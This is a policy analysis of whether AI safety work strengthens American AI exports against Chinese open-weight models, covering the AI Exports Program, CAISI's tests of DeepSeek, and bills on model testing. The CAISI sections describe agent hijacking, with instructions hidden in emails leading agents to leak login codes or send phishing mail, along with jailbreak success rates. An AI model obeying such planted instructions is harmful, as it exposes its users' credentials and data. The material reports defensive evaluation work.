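The Trump administration accepts much of this argument but rarely uses the word "safety". On 14 January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House subcommittee hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, that the United States had held a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He also promised a program to supply partners and allies with trusted AI systems, so that Chinese technology would not become the default, according to an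 Indian news agency's report in Siasat, *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*.

The agency, not Kratsios, used the word "trusted". Kratsios said that if the country acted decisively, "the American AI stack can become the dominant stack worldwide". He also called fragmented regulation "anti-innovation" and did not ask for the safety rules that some advocates think would earn foreign trust.

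### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department opened the program to applicants on 1 April 2026. Companies apply in groups called consortia that offer everything a foreign buyer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five required parts: chips and other infrastructure, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join a consortium, and no package may include their open-weight models.

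On the American AI Exports Program website, officials call these packages the "menu" they will offer foreign buyers. The government also gives the chosen groups priority when they apply for export licenses and refers them to federal lenders. The law firm Pillsbury suggests the money could come from ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026. The department does not guarantee a license, a loan or a sale.

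Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then the department had renamed the program "SI Exports", for "Super Intelligence". A second route, due to open on 30 November, lets companies form a group for a specific deal and supply only the parts the buyer needs.

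It is too early to say whether the packages will sell. Even good sales might prove little, because the government could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*.

The program also requires only some of what safety advocates want. Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and security, and which cybersecurity standards they will follow. The selection criteria do not mention testing models for dangerous abilities or checking that they do what their users intend. William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, used "trusted" to describe the buyers rather than the systems when he said the program would deliver "secure, scalable AI systems to trusted partners around the world".

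### What a buyer may mean by trust

A foreign buyer may want a model that resists attack, behaves predictably, keeps the buyer's data private, and gives answers that no government has slanted. It may also want access that nobody can cut off. How well a model meets these criteria depends on how the buyer uses it as well as who made it.

| What the buyer wants | American model, used over the internet | Chinese model, used over the internet | Chinese open-weight model on the buyer's own computers |
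|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack, predictable behavior | Good if the developer tests well | Weaker in US government tests of DeepSeek | The same weaknesses, though the buyer can add protections |
| Private data | Depends on the company and US law | Depends on the company and Chinese law | Data can stay with the buyer |
| Freedom from political influence | Depends on the company and Washington | The model may censor some topics | Censorship may remain in the model |
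| Assured supply | The company or Washington can end access | The company or Beijing can end access | Nobody can withdraw a copy |

Safety work mainly provides the first of these. Good security also helps protect privacy by keeping thieves away from customers' data, but it doesn't stop a government from demanding that data. Alignment doesn't prevent political influence, since a developer could deliberately train a model to favor one side. Safety tests also can't show whether Washington will still let a foreign hospital use the model next year.

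American open-weight models could also offer buyers data privacy and an assured supply, but many buyers who want both choose Chinese models anyway.

### How widely the world uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight language models have been downloaded more than American ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American models 723 million times. A year earlier, the American models were ahead, with 177 million downloads to 97 million. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

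These figures are a poor guide to the number of customers. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same small model every day adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and gives it to thousands of employees adds one. Models much smaller than the frontier ones make up about three quarters of downloads. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find the same trend in other data. They also promote investment in American open models, which gives them a reason to emphasize China's lead.

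Some people claim that Chinese models have risen from 1 percent to 30 percent of the world's AI workloads. The figures appear to come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13 percent over the year, while closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent.

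The claim therefore generalizes from the best weeks on one service to the whole world. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own servers. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they may respond to a low price faster than companies with long contracts.

Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic much higher, at 72.7 percent in January 2026, but they count only traffic to the most popular open models. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If that was still true in January, the Chinese share of all traffic was roughly a quarter.

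Researchers use Chinese models heavily too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that Chinese models account for 60.5 percent of open-weight use among papers that relied on a single family of models. Google's open-weight Gemma appears in 1.9 percent of papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7 percent. Scientists who only wanted an open model could have used either.

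American companies are far ahead in finished products such as chatbots. Luong (2026) wrote *Two Loops* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The study cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 percent of visits to language-model websites worldwide in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Website visits don't show which models companies have built into their own software, and Luong warns that this use is much harder to measure than downloads.

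### What buyers get for the price

None of these studies asked buyers why they chose a model. Luong suggests that companies may prefer American models for political and security reasons, even if Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper. The export argument predicts this preference, but Luong offers it only as a possible explanation. Habit or better products could also explain why American chatbots lead.

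Airbnb is a clearer case, since it is an American company and could easily have bought from an American supplier. Luong reports that it uses Qwen for customer-service chatbots because the model is cheap and about as capable as leading American ones. If Airbnb can overlook Qwen's Chinese origin, a company in Brazil or Indonesia may find it even easier to do so.

The savings can be large. In January 2026 a million tokens cost $1.20 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although both had the same score on an index that combines many tests. A more reliable model is worth the higher price if

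r × c > d

where r is how much it reduces the chance of failure on each task, c is what a failure costs the buyer, and d is the extra price per task.

Suppose a conversation with a customer uses 5,000 tokens, so the American model costs 1.8 cents more. If a failure costs $10 in refunds and staff time, the American model is worth the extra cost if it prevents at least one failure in about every 550 conversations. If a failure costs $10,000, as a mistake at a bank or hospital might, it needs to prevent only one in about every 550,000 conversations. Reliability should therefore matter far more to a hospital than to a company that answers questions about holiday bookings.

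A buyer can't detect such rare failures by trying a model for a few weeks, so independent tests could help American companies sell reliable systems. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the tests. They might reasonably want an organization other than CAISI to test the systems too, because CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export program.

Buyers also care about what a model's license allows. A permissive license lets a company adapt a model and build products on it without paying the developer. Luong found that Chinese labs released more models without restrictions in 2025 than American labs. A company that runs such a model itself pays for computers and engineers instead of paying for each token, which may suit a large company better than a small one.

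Quality probably explains much of the success of Chinese models among users who want open weights. Lambert and Brand report that the best Chinese open models have outscored the best American ones since late 2024. They think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people choose the best model by default. Anjney Midha has a similar theory that people choose the best tools available, but among open models those tools are often Chinese.

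American open models can still attract users. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for models of their size. But American companies have reasons not to release the weights of their best models. Luong reports that Meta turned away from open weights partly because Chinese labs had used its Llama models to improve their own.

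### Europe and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

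Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Cutting off foreign customers made American AI a less dependable purchase, and if Anthropic's understanding was correct, officials did it as a safety measure to prevent misuse.

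The European Commission responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more control over its own technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Thorsten Holz, a German security researcher, was struck that one foreign order could shut down a model overnight. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said access to AI was essential to national security and technological sovereignty, according to Antena 3's Romanian news article *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

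These statements show that the suspension alarmed officials and researchers, but they don't show that customers left. Anthropic had released Fable only that week, so few customers could have depended on it yet, and the company's other models kept working. The suspension probably matters more to governments deciding which technology to rely on for the next ten years.

Europeans may have to buy American AI even if they don't trust the supply. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build models to compete with Fable. He recommends that it secure access through contracts, investment in data centers and credible trade threats. Other researchers want Europe to build its own models. But one of them, Jonas Geiping, said that Europe lacks the data centers and electricity, and that the French company Mistral has fallen far behind. Chinese open-weight models are available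 now, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights.

The US government has the same worry. A week before the suspension, Trump had signed NSPM-11, which requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling an AI system that American troops depend on. A European government might want a similar guarantee from Washington. The export program's one concession is that, in exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models or most of the infrastructure in a package for its own country. That could let Mistral provide the model for France, but the program does not promise foreign buyers uninterrupted access to American models.

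### Malaysia and the supply of chips

A country that runs its own models still needs chips, and Malaysia has reason to worry about its supply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that chips sold there were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. The department put the rule in place without the usual notice and public comment.

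The concern is reasonable, since Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad, including in Malaysia. But the new rule applied to Malaysia even though it already required permits to export AI chips.

The department announced the 33 export packages on the same day, according to the Chinese news report *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* from IT之家. It was offering complete American AI systems to the world while making it harder for five possible customers to buy the chips. The two policies can work together if officials quickly approve licenses for the chosen packages, as planned under the program, but a Malaysian buyer would still need Washington's permission for each expansion.

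A buyer that ran a Chinese model on American chips would still have that dependence, but it would be less urgent because the buyer could keep using the chips and model it already had. A buyer that used an American model over the internet could lose access the same day, as Anthropic's customers did.

### Do trust and wide use decide the contest?

Klaassen and McDonald give trust a much larger role in their Stimson Center essay. They draw on the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country usually gains more from using a technology widely than from making small improvements to it. Models close to the frontier are good enough for most factories and hospitals, so on this view the advantage goes to the country that uses them widely. Klaassen and McDonald count on safety measures to win the public trust that wide use requires, and they hope the West will develop AI in a way "that others will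 want to follow".

If models close to the frontier are good enough, however, a cheap Chinese model may be good enough too. The essay's evidence is also about how much people trust AI in general, not whether foreign buyers trust American AI more than Chinese AI. Klaassen and McDonald cite UN polling in which trust in AI is highest in low-income countries and lowest in wealthy ones. Further proof of safety might persuade few more buyers in a country where people already trust AI and have little money to spend on it.

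Safety is more likely to win sales in regulated industries than in the mass market. Aubakirova and colleagues think closed models still set the standard for reliability, particularly in regulated and corporate work. They found that people pay more for AI in finance and health, and suggest that these users need greater accuracy. More than two thirds of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter was often roleplay and casual conversation, where mistakes do little harm. This pattern fits the calculation above, but Aubakirova and colleagues inferred users' motives from prices and usage rather than asking them. People also use Chinese models for serious work, since programming made up 40 to 60 percent of Qwen's traffic.

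Banks and hospitals are also the customers that would be harmed most by losing a system overnight. If an American developer offers them the most reliable model but cannot promise that the US government will let them keep using it, they may choose a slightly worse model that they can run themselves.

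## What did the DeepSeek releases of 2025 show about these arguments?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, but kept the weights secret and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1's weights for anyone to download, explained how it had trained the model, and let users read the reasoning.

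R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. The 130-day gap better measures how quickly DeepSeek followed, because competitors could see from the preview that the approach worked.

R1 also seemed cheap. DeepSeek said it spent only $5.58 million on training V3, the model it used to build R1. Bank of America called that figure misleading because it left out the cost of research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Investors sold technology stocks anyway, because R1 upset the assumption that a leading model requires billions of dollars and enormous computing capacity (Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025)). Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

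DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved R1, in May. V3.1 followed in August and combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model. V3.2 came out in December, along with V3.2-Speciale, a variant that reasons at greater length. By then the company had support from the top of the Chinese government. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025).

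### What people concluded in early 2025

Opponents of safety rules could take R1 as proof that the United States had no time to spare, since a 30-day test would use up almost a quarter of a 130-day lead. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Vance gave his Paris speech against "hand-wringing about safety" 22 days after its release.

Safety rules had not narrowed the American lead. When DeepSeek caught up with o1, no American law required a developer to test a model before release or to wait for the results. Biden's executive order had required only reports. The 130 days DeepSeek took to catch up also measure only how quickly it followed one new idea.

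Nine days after the release, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued instead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made controls on chips "even more existentially important". He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He said R1 had matched a newer model because the industry was at a "crossover point", where several companies could build good reasoning models. He expected this period to end quickly as developers scaled up the new kind of training behind these models, which would favor the companies with the most chips.

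Tim Fist of IFP made a similar argument. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that DeepSeek had built its model largely with American technology, which gave the United States leverage, and that Liang had named access to American chips as the only thing holding the company back. At an April 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, where Fist also testified, witnesses warned against dismissing Chinese progress as imitation and said that Chinese firms were making real breakthroughs (Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025)). If they were right, chip controls can slow Chinese labs but can't stop them from having good ideas.

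404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized Amodei's position as a wish to live under all-powerful AI that is American rather than Chinese. That is an objection to his goal, and he could still be right about chips. Later evidence fits his estimate of the gap better than his forecast. In 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind, within his range of seven to ten, but several companies can still build good reasoning models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* counted three Chinese developers with models of roughly equal ability. The United States still led, despite some investors' fears in January 2025, but its lead had not grown much.

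US officials took up the case for chip controls. In April the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The same month, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound" threat. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee recommended that the government expand and better enforce export controls, and that it prepare for a strategic surprise from advanced AI, partly by monitoring Chinese progress more closely.

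R1 gives less support to the argument for guarding model weights, because nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole any. The committee, citing testimony from OpenAI, claimed that DeepSeek had probably used "unlawful" distillation, but even if it did, guarding the weights would not have prevented that. In an account quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's output in the last part of that training. The denial does not cover the later training that turned V3 into R1, so it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used distillation.

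Some people also expected DeepSeek's weak safeguards to put buyers off. Amodei raised one of these weaknesses in an early interview with ChinaTalk, where he said the model gave out information about bioweapons. Nobody had good comparative figures until the US government tested the models in autumn 2025.

### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the main ones. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered matters such as security and censorship. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities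 and other agencies.

CAISI later listed many of the performance scores in its evaluation of a Moonshot model. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
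| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (hard school mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The best American model solved about 80 percent more of the cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, and about 20 percent more of the software tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which is fair for cyber tasks but not for science or mathematics, where V3.1 beat Opus 4. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American model of the four with open weights, on every test in the table except the two cyber tests. DeepSeek was improving fast, since V3.1 solved more than twice as many software tasks as R1 had.

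CAISI found that, despite DeepSeek's low prices, GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI counted the whole cost of doing a task, including retries and outside tools. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens and more attempts.

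The differences in security were much larger. In a simulated workplace, CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an agent summarizing a user's email might open a message containing an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, Ticong reports. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

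American agents are also vulnerable to determined attackers. In a public contest that CAISI helped analyze, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model.

CAISI tested the models with plainly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A company that builds a chatbot with R1-0528 would therefore have to add its own protections to keep criminals from using the chatbot.

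CAISI also asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

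Those figures understate the censorship, because a model that evades a question repeats no propaganda. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, counted evasive answers as failures. R1-0528 answered only one of the project's sensitive questions satisfactorily, or 2 percent. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It was also the hardest of the three DeepSeek models to hijack or jailbreak. Buyers who care about trust may want that security without the censorship.

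### The critics

Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes models without safeguards, so he has an interest in the dispute, but some of his objections are good.

Hartford's main complaint is that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running its weights. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, but someone who downloads the weights can run them on a computer that sends nothing to anyone. Hartford says the evaluation contains no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in the files.

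That is an important distinction, but the hijacking results still apply to developers who download DeepSeek's weights, because CAISI ran those weights on its own machines. The weights send nothing out by themselves, but an attacker who takes control of an agent with access to someone's email can make it send out a great deal. Hartford recommends adding a second model that screens questions and answers. This would help, but it takes work, and developers who don't know about the weakness won't do it.

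Testing the bare weights raises a different fairness problem. In a similar test the following year, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on and the Chinese models with none. CAISI chose this setup because it matches what each user would get, and warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. The comparison is therefore useful to someone choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company can make a model behave.

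Hartford also wrongly complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, which he himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He is right that CAISI left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. NIST's announcement also gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, so its readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek and how much from comparing open models with closed ones.

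The cost comparison has a similar weakness, because a different pair of models could have given a different result. CAISI compared V3.1 with a smaller American model that performed at about the same level, and it acknowledged the limits of this approach, according to Daily Security Review.

Hartford objects to CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check them. But keeping them private stops developers from training their models on the questions. DeepSeek's 2026 model did much better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. An independent laboratory could check CAISI's results by running the private tests without publishing them.

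The political presentation is the easiest part of CAISI's evaluation to criticize. Lutnick said in the announcement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though CAISI had tested only one foreign company. Hartford adds that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. This gives foreign buyers another reason to want tests from someone other than CAISI, but it doesn't make the hijacking figures wrong.

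### Who stayed away

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Texas banned the app from state devices the next day, and Australia removed it from government devices on 4 February. Taiwan told its government agencies not to use it. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April.

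These governments worried mainly about privacy and Chinese access to data, and acted about eight months before CAISI published its results. The House committee shared this concern, citing findings by the cybersecurity firm Feroot Security that the app sent user data through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States had banned from its market. The bans therefore support the idea that some buyers avoid systems they don't trust, but they don't show that buyers reward alignment or tests for dangerous abilities. A perfectly aligned chatbot that stored its users' questions in China would have raised the same objection.

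Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped CAISI's results would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm, compared DeepSeek's models to "Huawei on steroids". Governments could keep Huawei's equipment out of their telephone networks, but a model's weights are files that anyone can copy. Kristy Loke, a researcher quoted in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, called a ban on models "very different" from the one on Huawei's 5G equipment.

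### Who kept downloading

Developers mostly ignored the warnings. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, though some of this increase reflects a low starting point, because DeepSeek had few users outside China before R1. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than gpt-oss in its first month.

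Most of that growth came before CAISI published its figures, so it doesn't show that developers read them and ignored them. Later usage is better evidence. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and one of them was DeepSeek's (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). If poor security had put off large numbers of developers, DeepSeek would probably have dropped out of the top five. It might still have grown faster with better security, and some banks and hospitals may have stayed away without saying so.

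Openness seems to have mattered to DeepSeek's users. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that people liked R1 and V3 because they could run and adapt the models themselves and keep control of their data, rather than for top performance. For these users, downloading a Chinese model removed the data risk that had led governments to ban the app.

American companies can win these users too. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 percent as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5 percent as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had at least twice as many as R1. Publishing the weights helped, and OpenAI's reputation may have too.

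A developer may also have sensible reasons to accept a model that is easy to hijack. Hijacking costs nothing unless someone attacks, so the earlier rule for when a more reliable model is worth its price (r × c > d) needs one more factor:

q × r × c > d

where q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and r and c now refer to successful attacks instead of ordinary failures.

Suppose that a theft of login codes costs a company $10,000, and that the safer model reduces an attack's chance of success from 37 percent to 4 percent, as in CAISI's test. If the safer model costs 1.8 cents more per task, like the American model in the earlier customer service example, it is worth buying if attackers reach at least one task in about 180,000. A company that lets an agent read email from strangers could easily exceed that rate, while one that uses a model to sort its own documents may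 never face an attack. Many DeepSeek users in 2025 had little to lose from such attacks, but security could become a stronger selling point as more companies give agents access to email and passwords.

### DeepSeek V4 and safety since 2025

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations considered it the strongest Chinese model by a narrow margin. DeepSeek had adapted it to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly because Beijing wanted this, but American officials said DeepSeek had trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 in its report on that model, but did not do so for V4. If the officials are right, DeepSeek still depends on American hardware for its best models, as Amodei and Fist argued, but some of that hardware is getting past the export controls.

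CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger version, against newer American models. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching models about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro solved 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. The two models scored much closer on the older SWE-Bench Verified test, at 74 and 81 percent.

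In 2025 an American official could tell a foreign buyer that DeepSeek was both less secure and more expensive than American models. By May 2026 CAISI's figures no longer supported the claim about cost. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. That left security and performance as the main reasons to pay for an American model.

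CAISI's report on V4 contained no results on security or censorship, but its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), covered the security of both models. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, including V4. American closed models still resisted longer when CAISI used software that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

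DeepSeek's record is uneven. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded in 9.6 percent of attempts against V3.2 and 45.3 percent against V3.2-Speciale. Without a jailbreak, Speciale gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of requests, compared with 0.3 percent for V3.2. These results suggest that DeepSeek can make a model much harder to jailbreak but doesn't do so for every model it releases. They come from different tests than CAISI's, so they don't prove that V3.2 is ten times safer than R1-0528. Ticong reports that two other Chinese organizations, Huawei and Zhejiang University, built a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

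People who run an open-weight model can still strip its safeguards, but they have no reason to remove its resistance to hijacking, which protects them. If Chinese developers keep improving that resistance, American companies can't count on security to win customers for long unless they keep improving their own models too.

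## How far has Congress been persuaded?

DeepSeek's success alarmed members of both parties, but members can fear China without believing that safety rules would help the United States stay ahead. Members repeating that argument in public would be the weakest evidence that Congress believes it. Funding safety work because of the argument would be stronger evidence, and passing a law that places a duty on AI developers because of it would be the strongest. If Congress required safety tests only because voters were frightened, the law would not be evidence that the competitiveness argument had persuaded members.

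By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. Many members made the weak claim that safety was compatible with American leadership, but few said that safety would add to the lead.

Congress has not spent much on AI safety either. CAISI gets only about $10 million a year. Because it also tests Chinese models, a member can support its budget to monitor China without thinking that safer American models would help the country win.

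### Two attempts to require tests

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* tied safety to leadership more openly than any other bill. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate that December with four colleagues from both parties. The bill covered only the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to test each model before release and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Developers would also have had to meet federal security standards for protecting model weights.

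Those security standards follow directly from the argument that theft threatens the American lead. The sponsors justified the tests differently. They wrote that the government should address extreme risks, "yet also ensure" that American industry keeps an advantage over foreign adversaries. They presented safety and leadership as two goals to balance, without claiming that one produces the other. Senator Angus King's press release, *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024), also promised a "presumption of approval" to prevent unnecessary roadblocks. The sponsors would have had less need to offer that reassurance if they had thought the tests would help America win.

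A 90-day review would use up about three months of a seven-month lead. A developer that the office turned down could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each step could take another 90 days. The whole process could last nine months, longer than the lead. But only a developer whose model the office considered dangerous would face all three steps, and the bill was meant to hold back such models.

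The Senate never voted on the bill. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, records no action after the bill's introduction. The congressional session ended two weeks later, and Romney left the Senate. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, had hoped the bill would be a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. Part of its design returned in 2026, when a House bill proposed an under secretary of commerce for AI "security", a position similar to the 2024 bill's under secretary for AI "safety".

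Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a tougher bill in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would test models above the same threshold. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they took part. They would not have to pass the tests, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

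Anyone who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would equal 1.5 percent of $25 billion, Scott Alexander's low forecast for the cost of training GPT-6. A large company might simply pay the fine unless the government set it well above the minimum.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill barely uses the competitiveness argument. It mentions economic competitiveness once, in a list of things that AI could help or endanger, and doesn't mention China. It could even make model weights easier to steal, because any weights that a company gave the Energy Department would be stored in one more place. The department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but the bill sets no security standard for its copies of the weights.

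The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent that spring warning against European-style regulation. A year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that recent attacks by AI agents had removed doubts about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

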